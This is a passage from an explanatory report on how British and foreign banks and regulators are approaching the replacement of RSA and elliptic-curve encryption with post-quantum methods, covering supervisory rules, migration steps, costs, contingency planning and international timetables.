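These rules are less suited to stored messages, because a spy who copies encrypted mortgage files does not interrupt any service, so the bank stays within its tolerances. The PRA's requirement for effective risk management fits this case better, as does data protection law, which requires security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost. Neither sets a date for post-quantum encryption, so a regulator would have to show that waiting was unreasonable.

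The PRA set out its expectations for the use of outside suppliers in a 2021 supervisory statement on outsourcing. A bank remains responsible for work it outsources. The PRA expects it to make sure that controls such as encryption and key management protect its data, and to have a plan for leaving an important supplier. A bank that is asked about migration therefore cannot just refer the question to its cloud company. If its contract gives it no right to the information it needs to answer, it may have to negotiate one.

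The regulators can also deal directly with suppliers that the Treasury has designated as critical. Under rules in force since January 2025, a designated supplier must manage its technology and cyber risks, map the resources behind its services and test its resilience. The regulators can give it directions and, in serious cases, restrict its services to financial firms. They have no such powers over other suppliers that they do not regulate, so they have to rely mainly on those suppliers' contracts with financial firms.

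More specific expectations may follow. In July the Bank confirmed that it and the PRA would consult on how firms manage cyber and technology risk, according to the banks' trade association, UK Finance (2026). That consultation would be a natural place to turn the advice about inventories into a supervisory expectation. Until that happens, a bank that misses the 2028 milestone for a good reason has probably broken no rule. It is in a weaker position if it cannot say which of its payment systems use RSA, because it will struggle to show that it has mapped its important services properly.

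### Why hurry to methods that new research has weakened?

Anthropic's lattice papers lowered long-term confidence in the structured lattices behind the two main post-quantum standards. This gave banks a reason to hesitate, because a bank that migrates now might have to migrate again. In slides for a cryptography conference, the NCSC (2024) also warned that "rushing migration will lead to bad cyber security outcomes" and advised organisations to fit the work into their regular upgrades.

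The official reply is that the papers do not threaten the standards as people use them. Whitehouse wrote on 1 December that a practical attack would need "enormous" resources, according to KBY Technologies. Latacora, a security consultancy, agreed in *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026), calling the result "certainly no reason" to avoid post-quantum methods.

The public evidence suggests that a bank would be less safe if it waited and kept using the old methods. CIRG had already pointed out that the old methods would be easier for a quantum computer to break, and the secret discoveries concern algorithms already in use. Latacora and the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda think these discoveries are probably about common elliptic curves. If this informed guess is right, a bank that delayed would be relying on the method with the more immediate problem.

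The warning about rushing is still sound, especially for changes to live payment systems. Switching one to a new signature method before testing it properly could stop payments or leave a new security hole. A bank can hurry its inventory and its questions to suppliers with little risk to payments. The FPC's call for an "orderly" move and the NCSC's request for a measured approach both allow for this difference.

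#### Combining old and new methods

A bank can avoid relying on lattices alone by using the combined key exchange that Aaronson mentioned, in which a phone and a server derive their AES key from both an elliptic-curve result and a lattice-based one. The NCSC says popular browsers already do this.

Combining the old and new methods makes a connection harder to break, but also accepting connections that use only the old method gives attackers another way in. A bank may have to accept such connections during migration because some customers and counterparties have not upgraded. The NCSC therefore tells organisations to check that their systems are using the new methods and not falling back on the old ones. It also wants them to decide on the conditions for switching the old methods off.

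The NCSC considers an organisation fully protected against quantum computers once none of its systems rely on traditional public-key cryptography alone. A key exchange that combines traditional and post-quantum methods meets that standard if the post-quantum method is secure.

#### Keeping alternatives ready

Banks can also avoid depending on a single type of mathematics. They can already do this for signatures, because SLH-DSA, the third of NIST's 2024 standards, relies on hash functions, while ML-DSA relies on lattices. The shortest SLH-DSA signature is 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for ML-DSA. The extra length matters little for a contract that must stay valid for 30 years, or for an update to a device that checks a signature once a month, but it could matter more in a busy payment system designed for short messages.

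There is less choice for agreeing keys, because NIST's 2024 standards include only one method, which uses lattices. In March 2025 NIST chose a backup, HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes, and expected to finish the standard for it in 2027. A bank that buys equipment in the meantime can ask whether the supplier will be able to add HQC.

#### Making the next change easier

Whitehouse recommended cryptographic agility in his statement on the lattice papers, and the NCSC published a blog post on the subject two days later. The NCSC defined agility as the ability to adopt new algorithms and drop weaker ones "without disrupting operations", according to KBY Technologies, and treated it as a matter of degree. It also said that migration involves at least two changes, since an organisation first introduces the post-quantum methods and later withdraws the traditional ones. Banks will therefore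 have to change their cryptography more than once even if nobody finds a flaw in the new standards.

Suppose a bank's payment software calls RSA directly in 400 places. Replacing every call with ML-DSA might take three years, and replacing ML-DSA after a new discovery might take almost as long. If the bank instead moved all 400 calls to one shared component and changed the method there, the first migration might take four years, but the second might take only weeks, plus testing. A bank worried about lattices gains more from that extra year of work than from a year of waiting.

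Agility has limits, because some old devices cannot run a new method at all and each additional option can be configured wrongly. A bank also cannot use a signature method that its counterparties cannot check. This last limit matters most if regulators do want contingency plans for a sudden failure, because a bank can switch within days only to a method that the other banks and the payment system already support.

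## How does a bank replace its encryption, and what does it cost?

A bank replaces its encryption one system at a time, over several years. Software supplies the new encryption methods ready to use, so most of the effort goes into finding the old ones and arranging the change with suppliers and other banks. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), an American consultancy, estimates that the world's banks will spend about $12 billion if the change is orderly and $25 billion if they have to hurry. These figures come from *البنوك تستعد لدفع فاتورة سيبرانية بمليارات الدولارات* (Arnold, Foy and colleagues, 2026), a *Financial Times* article that the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan* published in Arabic.

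### Finding the old encryption

The work begins with the cryptographic inventory that the Bank of England asked for in July. For each system that uses RSA, engineers need to know whether it does so to agree keys or to sign, how long the key is, what data it protects and who would have to change it. FS-ISAC, a group through which financial firms share information about cyber threats, also advises banks to note where systems store their keys and how long each key stays in use, according to American Banker's *FS-ISAC*. The group regards migration as continuing work rather than a single swap, so banks have to keep the inventory current as systems change.

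Monitoring software can record which encryption methods two machines use when they connect, but it misses a job that runs once a year. Tools that search program code cannot easily check a product that the supplier delivers as a finished program. Core banking systems, which keep the record of customers' balances, can be the hardest to examine. Some are decades old and the programmers who wrote them have retired, so they may use an encryption routine that no surviving document mentions.

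According to *The Cryptographic Iceberg Inside a Mobile Banking Transaction* (Ivezic, 2026), a single phone payment triggers millions of cryptographic operations across nine parties. Many of those operations probably use AES or hash functions, which don't need replacing. But a bank can inspect only its own part of the payment chain.

Many banks are at an early stage of replacing their encryption. Arnold and colleagues report that the European Banking Authority surveyed 85 banks in the European Union this year and found that 8% had a working roadmap for migration.

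### Deciding what to change first

A bank then ranks its systems by how much harm broken encryption would cause and how long their data must stay secret. A system that signs large payments ranks high for harm, even though most payment details soon lose their value to a spy. A link that carries mortgage files to a backup site ranks high for secrecy. The ranking can go wrong if every department calls its own system critical, or if managers start with the easy systems to report early progress.

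To check whether it can migrate in time to keep data secret, the bank can use Mosca's test. The test adds the years the data must stay secret to the years migration will take, and compares the total with the years until the encryption fails. Suppose, for illustration, that mortgage files must stay secret for 7 years, migration takes 5 and the encryption fails in 10. The total of 12 years exceeds 10, so the bank would finish migrating too late to protect some of the files.

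The two-year excess also means that two years' worth of files are at risk, those sent between years 3 and 5. A file sent in year 2 is safe because it stops being sensitive in year 9, before the encryption fails in year 10. A file sent just before migration ends in year 5 must stay secret until year 12, so an attacker who recorded it could read it while it is still sensitive. If the encryption fails sooner, more files are at risk.

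| Years until encryption fails | Files exposed if an attacker recorded them | Position of signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Those sent between years 3 and 5 | Replaced 5 years before the failure |
| 7 | All those sent from today until migration ends | Replaced 2 years before the failure |
| 4 | The same, plus those sent in the previous 3 years | Open to forgery for 1 year |

In the last case, the old encryption fails while the bank is still using it, so for a year an attacker can read new files as the bank sends them.

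Ranking systems can reduce the exposure without speeding up the whole programme. If the bank changes the key exchange for mortgage files by year 2, the total falls to 9 years. No files are exposed if the encryption fails in 10 years, and if it fails in 7, two years' worth are exposed instead of five. The test's weakness is that anyone who does not know the secret discoveries can only guess when the encryption will fail. A bank can try several estimates and start with the systems that fail the test under most of them.

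For most signatures, the sum doesn't include the years that data must stay secret, because a forged payment instruction is useful only while recipients still accept the old signature method.

Long-lived contracts are an exception, but a bank can protect them by adding a post-quantum signature and a trusted date while the old signature is still reliable. This would later show that the document existed before anyone could forge it. Some equipment is harder to protect because it checks the signature on each software update with a public key that its owner cannot change. If a supplier starts selling a post-quantum version in 3 years, and a bank buys the old version the day before and keeps it for 10 years, the old signature method has to stay secure for 13 years. A bank therefore has reason to change its buying rules early, even for equipment that holds no long-lived secrets.

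### Suppliers, key storage and cards

Large banks have to coordinate this work with hundreds of suppliers, according to JD Supra's *Crypto-Procrastination*. A bank needs to ask each supplier which post-quantum standards its product will support and when, and whether the bank's current hardware can run them. A supplier that advertises a "quantum-safe" product may have changed only the key exchange, not the signatures. The supplier may also be waiting for the maker of one of its components.

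The hardware security modules that hold a bank's signing keys are a common source of delay. A software update can add a new method to some of them, but older ones may lack the memory or speed to run it, in which case the bank has to buy new ones. Banks usually want modules that an approved laboratory has tested, and testing a new design can take more than a year. Staff also have to create new keys, because they cannot convert an RSA key into a post-quantum one. They do this in a supervised ceremony, often with several people each holding part of the access code, and then send new certificates to everyone who checks the bank's signatures.

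Payment cards depend less on public-key cryptography than online banking does. When a shop's terminal contacts the customer's bank, the chip usually proves it is genuine with a symmetric key it shares with the bank, and a break in RSA would not reveal that key. But a ticket gate or a terminal on a plane may have to check the card without contacting the bank, which it does by verifying an RSA signature made by the chip. A card commonly sends at most 256 bytes in one reply, so it would need ten replies to send a 2,420-byte ML-DSA signature. Customers expect a contactless payment to take about half a second. Banks can replace cards as they expire, but other companies own most of the terminals. The move from magnetic stripes to chips took almost twenty years.

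A bank compiling an inventory of its encryption can miss a weak point in its cash machines. A machine may protect PINs with symmetric encryption but receive the keys over a network connection that relies on RSA. If the bank records only the symmetric encryption, it will miss the RSA connection.

### Testing, then running old and new together

The longer keys and signatures cause many of the problems in testing. A 2,048-bit RSA signature is 256 bytes long, and an ML-DSA signature is 2,164 bytes longer. With one signature for each of the 208,000 daily CHAPS payments, the switch would add about 450 megabytes a day, which a modern computer can easily store. But an old program may reserve exactly 256 bytes for a signature and cut off the rest or reject the message. Central banks have run their own trials to look for such problems in payment systems.

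Equipment between the two ends can also fail. In April 2024 Google made a combined elliptic-curve and lattice key exchange the default in Chrome on desktop computers. This made the browser's opening message too long for a single network packet, and some servers and firewalls dropped the connection because their programmers had assumed the message would always fit in one. A bank could find the same fault in equipment that has worked for years.

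LGT, a private bank owned by Liechtenstein's princely family, has tried a combined key exchange in its live online banking service. *LGT advances post-quantum migration with banking pilot* (Gayton, 2026) reports that the pilot tested whether different systems could work together and that customers noticed no disruption. LGT described the pilot at an event held by DigiCert, a company that sells certificates, so this is the bank's own account and not an independent test. It is still evidence that a bank can start now with the connection to its customers, which is one of the easier places to begin because the bank controls the server and popular browsers already support the new method.

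Replacing signatures requires more cooperation between a bank and its partners. During the changeover, the bank can attach both an old and a new signature to each message, so partners that have not upgraded can still check the old one. This keeps payments moving, but a partner is protected only when it requires the new signature.

### Switching over and retiring the old keys

A cautious bank first moves a small group of users and keeps a way to go back. In April 2018 TSB instead moved its customers to a new core system over a weekend, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to digital banking. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. A rushed change to the cryptography in a core system could fail in a similar way, although TSB's move was not about encryption.

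Once the new method works, the bank has to refuse the old one, but one unprepared partner can delay this. Certificate companies were due to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates at the start of 2016, but the British payment company Worldpay still had about 10,000 card terminals that could not use its successor. Mozilla agreed to an exception so that shops could keep taking payments. If a bank has no firm date for ending such exceptions, its old method can stay in use for years.

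A payment network can set the deadline for replacing encryption for everyone who uses it. Meghji (2026), in *Is the U.S. Banking System Ready for a Post-Quantum Future?*, argues that the hardest deadline for American banks comes from Swift and foreign supervisors, not from Washington. Even if a bank's own supervisor let it wait, the bank would lose access to a network that stopped accepting its digital signatures.

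Finally, the bank cancels the old certificates and destroys the old secret keys. It must keep any key that unlocks old backups until staff have encrypted those backups again with a new key, because they would otherwise become unreadable. The bank then destroys the old backup key too, so that nobody can steal it.

### If the old method breaks first

If someone publishes a working attack next week, the bank will have no time left before its encryption fails and will have to operate with systems it has not yet changed. It will then need the contingency plan that regulators reportedly asked for.

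According to Arnold and colleagues, Braddick told the Treasury Committee on 1 December that the PRA was already talking to banks about the possibility of someone breaking their encryption. She added that regulators had expected this risk to come from quantum computing, but that frontier AI now seemed a possible source. Business Quarter's paraphrase of her evidence is much less explicit.

No regulator is reported to have published a model plan, but the way banks use encryption suggests what one would need.

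**Who decides.** Regulators advised banks and insurers in November to make cyber security a board responsibility, according to *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026). A board cannot easily meet at short notice outside working hours, so it should name in advance an executive, and a deputy, who can suspend a service. It should also agree what evidence would justify a suspension, such as confirmation from the NCSC or a forgery that the bank's own experts have checked. Without that agreement, a bank might have closed its app in late November because of a rumour.

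Which services a bank should restrict depends on what the attacker can do. If decrypting one recorded connection takes weeks of computing, the bank can stop sending long-lived secrets and let ordinary payments continue. If the attacker can forge signatures quickly, the bank might first block large payments, payments to new recipients and changes to customers' contact details. It might also have to suspend its app, because a phone could no longer tell the bank's server from an impostor's. The update that repairs the app also relies on a signature, so the bank would need help from the companies that make phones and their software.

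**How to identify customers.** Passkeys, which let people log in without a password, would not be safe because they rely on public-key signatures. A device that generates one-time codes from a secret it shares with the bank would still produce correct codes, but the customer might type one into a fake website. Staff could instead check a card and PIN in a branch, or call the customer on a number the bank already holds. Both are slow, so a bank with millions of customers would have to limit them to urgent requests.

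To keep payments going in an emergency, banks could exchange AES keys by courier in advance and use them to authenticate messages. If 35 organisations each shared a different key with every other, they would need 35 × 34 ÷ 2 = 595 keys. They would need only 35 if each shared one key with the operator of the payment system, but then they would all depend on the operator. Confirming every CHAPS payment with a five-minute phone call instead would take more than 17,000 hours of staff time a day, so banks would have to decide which payments go first. Wages and payments that keep another firm from defaulting would be obvious candidates. Card payments approved with symmetric keys might continue if the connections that carry them still worked.

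One bank cannot arrange most of this alone. *Banks Face Multibillion-Dollar Cyber Overhaul* (Turner, 2026) reports that the Treasury, the NCSC, UK Finance and senior bankers attended the first meeting of the Systemic Resilience Council. They are among those who would have to agree on a shared fallback.

The British government's AI minister suggested that people open a second bank account in case a cyber attack cut them off from their money (Woollacott, 2026, *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says*). A second account would help if one bank's systems failed, but much less if the weakness were in a method that both banks used.

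### What the work may cost

Going by BCG's two global estimates, rushing the work would add $13 billion to the cost, roughly doubling it. This is plausible because a bank in a hurry has to replace hardware that would have lasted several more years and compete with other banks for the same specialists. JD Supra reports that FS-ISAC had already warned that delay could leave banks too little time to do the work.

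The estimate for British banks is $625 million to $1.2 billion, but the evidence for it is thin. It appears in a short news summary on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, which does not name the BCG document it comes from. The British range is about 5% of the global one at both ends, so BCG may have given Britain a fixed share instead of counting what British banks need to replace, though this is a guess from the arithmetic. Arnold and colleagues describe the global figures as BCG's latest estimates but do not name a publication either. Neither article explains whether the totals include suppliers' costs or the work of banks' own staff.

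BCG's earlier paper, *How Quantum Computing Will Upend Cybersecurity* (2025), warned that the change "won't be cheap" and told businesses to start as soon as possible to avoid rising costs. The advice may be sound, but clients should know that BCG also sells advice on technology and security, so it can profit when banks hurry.

However, the estimates do not look inflated beside other figures. In 2024 the White House expected the US government to spend about $7.1 billion on its own migration between 2025 and 2035, excluding national security systems. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, planned to spend $18 billion on technology in 2025 alone. If anything, $12 billion for all the world's banks seems low, unless it leaves out upgrades that banks would have made anyway.

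Doing nothing could cost far more. Citi estimates that a one-day quantum attack on a large American bank's access to payments could cost the US economy up to $3.3 trillion (American Banker, *Citi*). Even the $25 billion would be worth spending if it reduced the chance of such a loss by one percentage point, since 1% of $3.3 trillion is $33 billion. But $3.3 trillion is the top of Citi's range and depends on failures spreading from one bank. Banks might also spend too little if regulators left them alone, because they pay for the upgrade while most of the loss would fall on other people.

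Arnold and colleagues report that executives at several British and European banks accept they must speed up, though some expect to need several months just to understand the threat and decide how to respond. One large investor in European banks thinks security costs could wipe out the savings banks hope to make from AI.

### Did HSBC move all its technology staff to cyber defence?

HSBC is the only large British bank reported to have reorganised its staff that week. Stuart Riley, its chief information officer, said the bank was directing all available technology resources to cyber defence until the end of 2026 and pausing non-mandatory system changes, according to EconoTimes' *HSBC Puts Nonmandatory System Changes on Hold for Cybersecurity Push* (2026). He said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

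Other outlets made stronger claims. CFi.CN reported an order to all technology staff, and Quinn (2026), in *HSBC Puts Entire Tech Workforce on Cyber Defence Duty*, wrote that the bank had "allegedly" moved nearly all of them. Butcher, in *HSBC's entire team is focused on cybersecurity*, attributed the story to Sky News, and the others may have relied on the same report. EconoTimes prints Riley's name in Chinese characters, which suggests it worked from a translation. The articles therefore do not independently confirm one another.

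The core of the story is credible because it names the executive and reports a specific instruction. "All available" resources is also more believable than the entire workforce, since HSBC still needs people to run its payments and cash machines.

None of these articles shows that HSBC's staff are replacing its encryption. EconoTimes says the aim is to make the bank better able to withstand cyber attacks, and mentions threats to cryptography only as background. The order also had about four weeks left, a period when many banks limit system changes because of Christmas and the year-end accounts. HSBC could use that time to fix software flaws and fill gaps in its inventory, but not to finish replacing its encryption.

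## What have other central banks and international bodies said and asked?

After the rumours spread in late November, the European Central Bank (ECB), Switzerland's financial regulator and a senior official of the Financial Stability Board commented publicly on threats to banks' encryption or the need to replace it. None of these statements is reported to have set a new deadline. On 4 December Sexton was still asking whether the US Federal Reserve would comment too. Banks abroad are mostly working from older advice, which officials wrote with quantum computers in mind.

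### Statements after 25 November

Arnold and colleagues reported that the ECB was preparing a letter to the heads of the euro area's largest banks, pressing them to speed up their migration and asking how far they had got. They cited one person familiar with the plan. The ECB itself said only that it was closely monitoring what advanced AI and quantum technologies meant for the banks it supervises and the payment services it runs.

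The ECB had promised the letter five months earlier. In July, Claudia Buch, who chairs its Supervisory Board, told bank chief executives in *Letter on AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) that the ECB would cover the danger to encryption "in a separate letter in due course". The secret discoveries were therefore not the reason for planning the letter, though they may have changed its timing or tone.

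People familiar with the matter also told Arnold and colleagues that central banks and regulators feared causing panic by bringing the target dates forward. This makes the unchanged dates less reassuring, since an authority might privately want banks to finish earlier without changing the published date. Whitehouse of the NCSC said the British timetable was adequate but would stay under review, and encouraged organisations that could move early to do so.

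On 3 December Martin Moloney, deputy secretary general of the Financial Stability Board, which Bailey chairs, told a banking conference in London that it was "not obvious or clear how we get to where we need to" in supervising banks' defences against hacking and decryption. Reuters called this one of the bluntest remarks yet by a financial watchdog, in a report that The Jerusalem Post published as *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks, official warn*. Moloney doubted that making banks hold more capital, the regulators' usual remedy, was the right one. Capital absorbs losses but doesn't help a bank identify which payment instructions are genuine.

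The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) said the same day that firms should plan their migration in advance, repeating advice it had given in July.

Sexton, writing for American mortgage brokers, expected attention to turn to the Federal Reserve's meeting the following week. A warning there was unlikely, because the meeting is about interest rates and the Federal Reserve usually gives banks supervisory advice through separate letters, guidance and speeches. On 29 September, its top bank supervisor, Michelle Bowman, had spoken about AI and cyber attacks. According to Campbell's *Bowman* (2026), she wanted boards and managers to work actively to prevent incidents, and supervisors to adjust their demands to a bank's size and complexity.

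### The euro area

The ECB directly supervises a little over 100 large banks. By late May it had formally told banks to fix their technology faster because of AI, while US regulators had set no formal expectations (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*). In July the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the EU's whole financial system, issued a warning about cyber risks from frontier AI. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities supported the warning and promised to clarify what they expected of firms (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026, *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions*).

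Buch's letter, published on 7 July, gave banks until 31 October to submit action plans for repairing known security flaws quickly and recovering from attacks, according to *ECB urges banks to draw up action plans addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), a notice from Austria's regulator, the FMA. The letter mentioned encryption only at the end, where Buch wrote that adopting post-quantum cryptography might take longer but "must start now". She attributed the danger to quantum computing and, like the Bank of England in July, treated AI and the failure of encryption as related but separate problems.

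The letter has more legal weight than the Bank's advice because it is based on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has bound financial firms since January 2025. The consultancy ADVISORI, which helps firms comply, wrote in *ECB requires action plan on AI-enabled cyber threats by 31 October 2026* that the action plan was essentially an accelerated DORA programme.

DORA's detailed rules also require a firm's encryption policy to provide for changing cryptographic methods, where necessary, in response to developments in cryptanalysis. A firm that cannot make the change must reduce and monitor the risk in some other way. Firms must also keep a register of certificates for at least their critical or important functions, which amounts to part of a cryptographic inventory.

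This wording suits the situation of December 2026 well, perhaps by luck. A new mathematical weakness counts as a development in cryptanalysis whoever finds it and whatever machine is needed to exploit it, so a supervisor does not have to argue about when a quantum computer will arrive. The phrase "where necessary" is harder to apply, because a bank cannot easily judge whether a change is necessary when the discovery is secret. The rules also contain no date for post-quantum encryption.

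The dates come from a roadmap that EU member states published in June 2025. It recommends that countries begin by the end of 2026, finish the highest-risk uses by the end of 2030 and finish most of the rest by the end of 2035. The recommendations are addressed to governments and cover the whole economy. The 2030 date is very close to the NCSC's target of January 2031 for the most urgent work.

### The G7 roadmap

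The US Treasury and the Bank of England lead the G7 Cyber Expert Group, which brings together financial authorities from seven large economies. In September 2024 the group issued a statement on the benefits and dangers of quantum computing. HM Treasury (2026) published the group's roadmap for replacing encryption in the financial sector on 13 January.

The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Advancing a coordinated roadmap for the transition to post-quantum cryptography* states that it "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations". It is meant to inform firms and authorities and to encourage them to move in a coordinated way towards post-quantum methods and cryptographic agility. Arnold and colleagues describe 2035 as the group's deadline for the financial sector to migrate completely, but "deadline" is too strong a word. The roadmap does not bind banks, though a supervisor could ask why a bank's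 plan ends later than 2035.

The G7's final date, 2035, is the same as Britain's, but the Bank of England helped lead the G7's work and the NCSC had already published that date. The match is therefore also weaker evidence that 2035 is a sensible target than if the G7 and Britain had worked it out separately.

### The Bank for International Settlements and its payment trials

The BIS does not supervise commercial banks, so its influence depends on research and on trials with central banks. Its main paper on the subject is *Quantum-readiness for the financial system* (Auer, Dodson and colleagues, 2025). The paper advises the financial system to start preparing now, beginning with staff awareness and an inventory of the cryptography in use. It describes post-quantum cryptography as a workable near-term solution, though difficult to put in place.

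The trials, called Project Leap, show some of what that would involve. In 2023 the French and German central banks set up a link between Paris and Frankfurt that combined traditional and post-quantum encryption, and sent test payment messages over it. They tested whether the new methods could keep messages secret in transit, but not whether a payment system would accept a post-quantum signature, which matters more for preventing forged instructions.

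In the project's next phase, which ended in December 2025, the team used a post-quantum method to sign liquidity transfers, which move central bank money from one account to another. The team ran these transfers through TARGET2, the euro area's system for large payments. TARGET2 is the euro's counterpart to CHAPS and handles more than €2 trillion a day on average. Every test passed, according to *Payments and the Race to Quantum Safety*, an article on PostQuantum.com.

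This is good evidence that a major payment system can be adapted to check the new signatures. It is weaker evidence of how fast the system would run on a busy day, which had worried the Bank of England in 2025. A trial by a few central banks also cannot show what will happen in the old software of the many commercial banks that would have to send such messages, where many of the faults that delay a migration are likely to be.

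### Singapore, Hong Kong and Switzerland

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, sent financial firms an advisory on quantum computing in February 2024, before the US had finished the first post-quantum standards. It asked firms to make sure that senior managers and suppliers understood the danger, to keep an inventory of their cryptography, to decide which systems to migrate first, and to make their systems able to change cryptographic methods easily. The advisory was not binding and gave no date for completing the migration.

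In 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the French central bank exchanged emails signed and encrypted with post-quantum methods. That year the Singapore authority also recruited four banks, including HSBC, to test quantum key distribution, which uses the physics of light to share an encryption key between two places. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre does not recommend that technology for government or military use, partly because it needs special equipment and does not prove who is at the other end of the line.

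Hong Kong's central bank this year gave the city's banks a preliminary average score of 2.3 out of 10 for quantum readiness and said half had no formal post-quantum plan, according to Arnold and colleagues. Publishing the score may embarrass slow banks into action, but an average doesn't show whether the payment system's largest members are among the least prepared, which matters most to the system.

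FINMA surveyed 60 Swiss banks, insurers, asset managers and infrastructure firms between November 2025 and January 2026. According to CMS's *FINMA guidance warns Swiss financial institutions should prepare for post-quantum cyber risks*, about two thirds expected that by 2036 a quantum computer could break RSA with 2,048-bit keys within a day. Yet 72% had neither planned nor taken measures. If migration takes ten years, the time the NCSC allowed in 2025, a firm that starts in 2027 will finish in 2037. Most of those surveyed think a quantum computer could break its encryption before then.

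FINMA responded in July with guidance that firms should have a roadmap by mid-2027. FINMA (2026) also suggested an inventory, a risk analysis for each institution, early protection for data that a spy might store, and work with suppliers. No Swiss law specifically requires a financial firm to be safe from quantum computers, according to the Swiss Financial Innovation Desk's *Action Plan to a Quantum Safe Financial Future*. But FINMA said many firms needed to act to keep meeting its existing requirements on operational risk and resilience. The PRA could make the same argument under its own rules.

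These surveys can't be used to rank countries because they measured different things. The European Banking Authority counted working roadmaps, Hong Kong counted formal plans, and FINMA asked about measures of any kind. Hong Kong could therefore count a bank that had a board-approved plan but nothing in operation, while the EU might not. All three still found many firms that had barely begun.

### American deadlines and private lenders

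The United States has the firmest dates, but it set them for its own government. An executive order of June 2026 tells agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by 31 December 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. The main federal target had been 2035. Pape (2026) reported in *Trump moves up federal quantum-encryption deadlines* that the change followed research published earlier in the year that had reduced the resources needed to break current encryption. The government had therefore shortened its timetable months before the companies announced their discoveries. There was no reported panic, although a deadline for government computers is less likely to frighten bank customers.

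The order calls for protecting secret data a year earlier than digital signatures. That suits a government that must keep secrets for a long time, but the FPC was mainly concerned about forgery in the financial system.

None of these dates binds a private lender as such, Sexton notes. They could still reach some lenders by two routes:

- The order calls for a proposed contracting rule by 19 December 2026. It would make certain government contractors meet the post-quantum standards by the end of 2030. The order does not define which contractors, so a bank that issues payment cards to federal employees, for example, cannot yet tell whether it would be covered.
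- Mortgage lenders and brokers regulated by the Federal Trade Commission must already use encryption consistent with "current cryptographic standards". A lender still relying on RSA alone in 2036, after NIST's cut-off date, would struggle to call it current.

Neither route gives the banking system a timetable. American bank regulators could probably go further if they wanted to. Meghji proposes four remedies and says three would need no new legal powers.

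### Who blames AI, and who blames quantum computers?

The requests are much the same everywhere, but the authorities give different reasons for them.

| Authority | What it asks of firms | Main dates | Legal force | Threat to encryption it cites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Inventory and migration plan; largest firms to beat the national timetable | 2028, 2031 and 2035, from the NCSC | Advice, supported by existing resilience rules | Quantum computers and frontier AI |
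| ECB | Start adopting post-quantum methods now | End of 2030 and 2035, from the EU roadmap | DORA binds firms but has no post-quantum date | Quantum computers |
| G7 Cyber Expert Group | Coordinated migration and agility | 2035 | None | Quantum computers |
| FINMA | Roadmap, inventory and work with suppliers | Roadmap by mid-2027 | Guidance, supported by existing risk rules | Quantum computers |
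| MAS | Inventory, priorities and agility | None in the 2024 advisory | Advice | Quantum computers |
| US government | Migration of federal systems | End of 2030 and 2031 | Binds agencies, not private lenders | Quantum computers; the NSA also cites AI |

Among these financial authorities, only the Bank of England has said in a published document that AI might itself compromise public-key methods, and its wording was ambiguous. The ECB mentioned AI and quantum technology together in December but did not say that AI could defeat encryption. The Jerusalem Post links Moloney's remarks to "quantum-powered decryption".

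The main reason is probably timing. The BIS, G7 and Singaporean documents, Buch's letter and FINMA's guidance all predate the HAWK result, while the FPC wrote four months after it. The ECB's promised letter will be a better test of whether other authorities now share the FPC's view.

The reason for migrating does not change most of the work, since a bank needs the same inventory either way, but it does affect the order. A bank that also fears a sudden mathematical discovery has reason to prepare a fallback before it finishes migrating, and to care more about being able to change encryption methods a second time.

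### Why uneven timetables are a problem for cross-border payments

An international payment often passes through a chain of banks, because the sender's bank may have no account with the recipient's bank. Suppose a company in a country with a 2035 deadline pays a supplier in Frankfurt through a bank in London. If the London and Frankfurt banks replaced their digital signatures in 2030 but the company's bank has not, the London bank still has to accept that bank's old signatures.

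If someone learned to forge the old signatures in 2033, they could send the London bank an instruction that appeared to come from the company's bank. The forged signature would pass the check, and London would send the payment on to Frankfurt with its own genuine post-quantum signature, which shows only that London sent the message. The fraud could succeed even though both banks had finished moving to post-quantum signatures three years earlier. The forger would also have to get the message onto a network such as Swift and past the banks' fraud checks, but the banks would have lost one of their main defences.

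London could refuse old signatures from 2031. It would then be safe from this fraud, but the company would have to find another route for its payments or stop making them. Regulators in countries that migrate early may therefore have to choose between security and access, and the banks cut off would probably be in poorer countries with smaller technology budgets. The industry group FS-ISAC (2025) asked for global coordination in a white paper. American Banker reports that the group cited banks' dependence on payment networks, cloud companies and one another.

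Banks also have to agree on the method. German and French security agencies favour combining traditional and post-quantum key exchange, whereas the NSA does not require this for national security systems. Germany also recommends FrodoKEM, which is based on unstructured lattices and which NIST did not choose as a standard. China is developing its own post-quantum standards. Anthropic's lattice papers may widen these differences, because they strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which a cautious government could now prefer. A bank that operates in several countries might have to support, test and maintain several methods.

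Another obstacle, according to Moloney, is that governments treat these risks as a matter of national security and may disagree about what to do. The secret discoveries are an extreme case. A central bank whose government, unlike Britain's, received no classified briefing would have to decide how hard to press its banks without knowing which algorithm is weaker. Those banks might meanwhile be exchanging payments with banks advised by people who do know.
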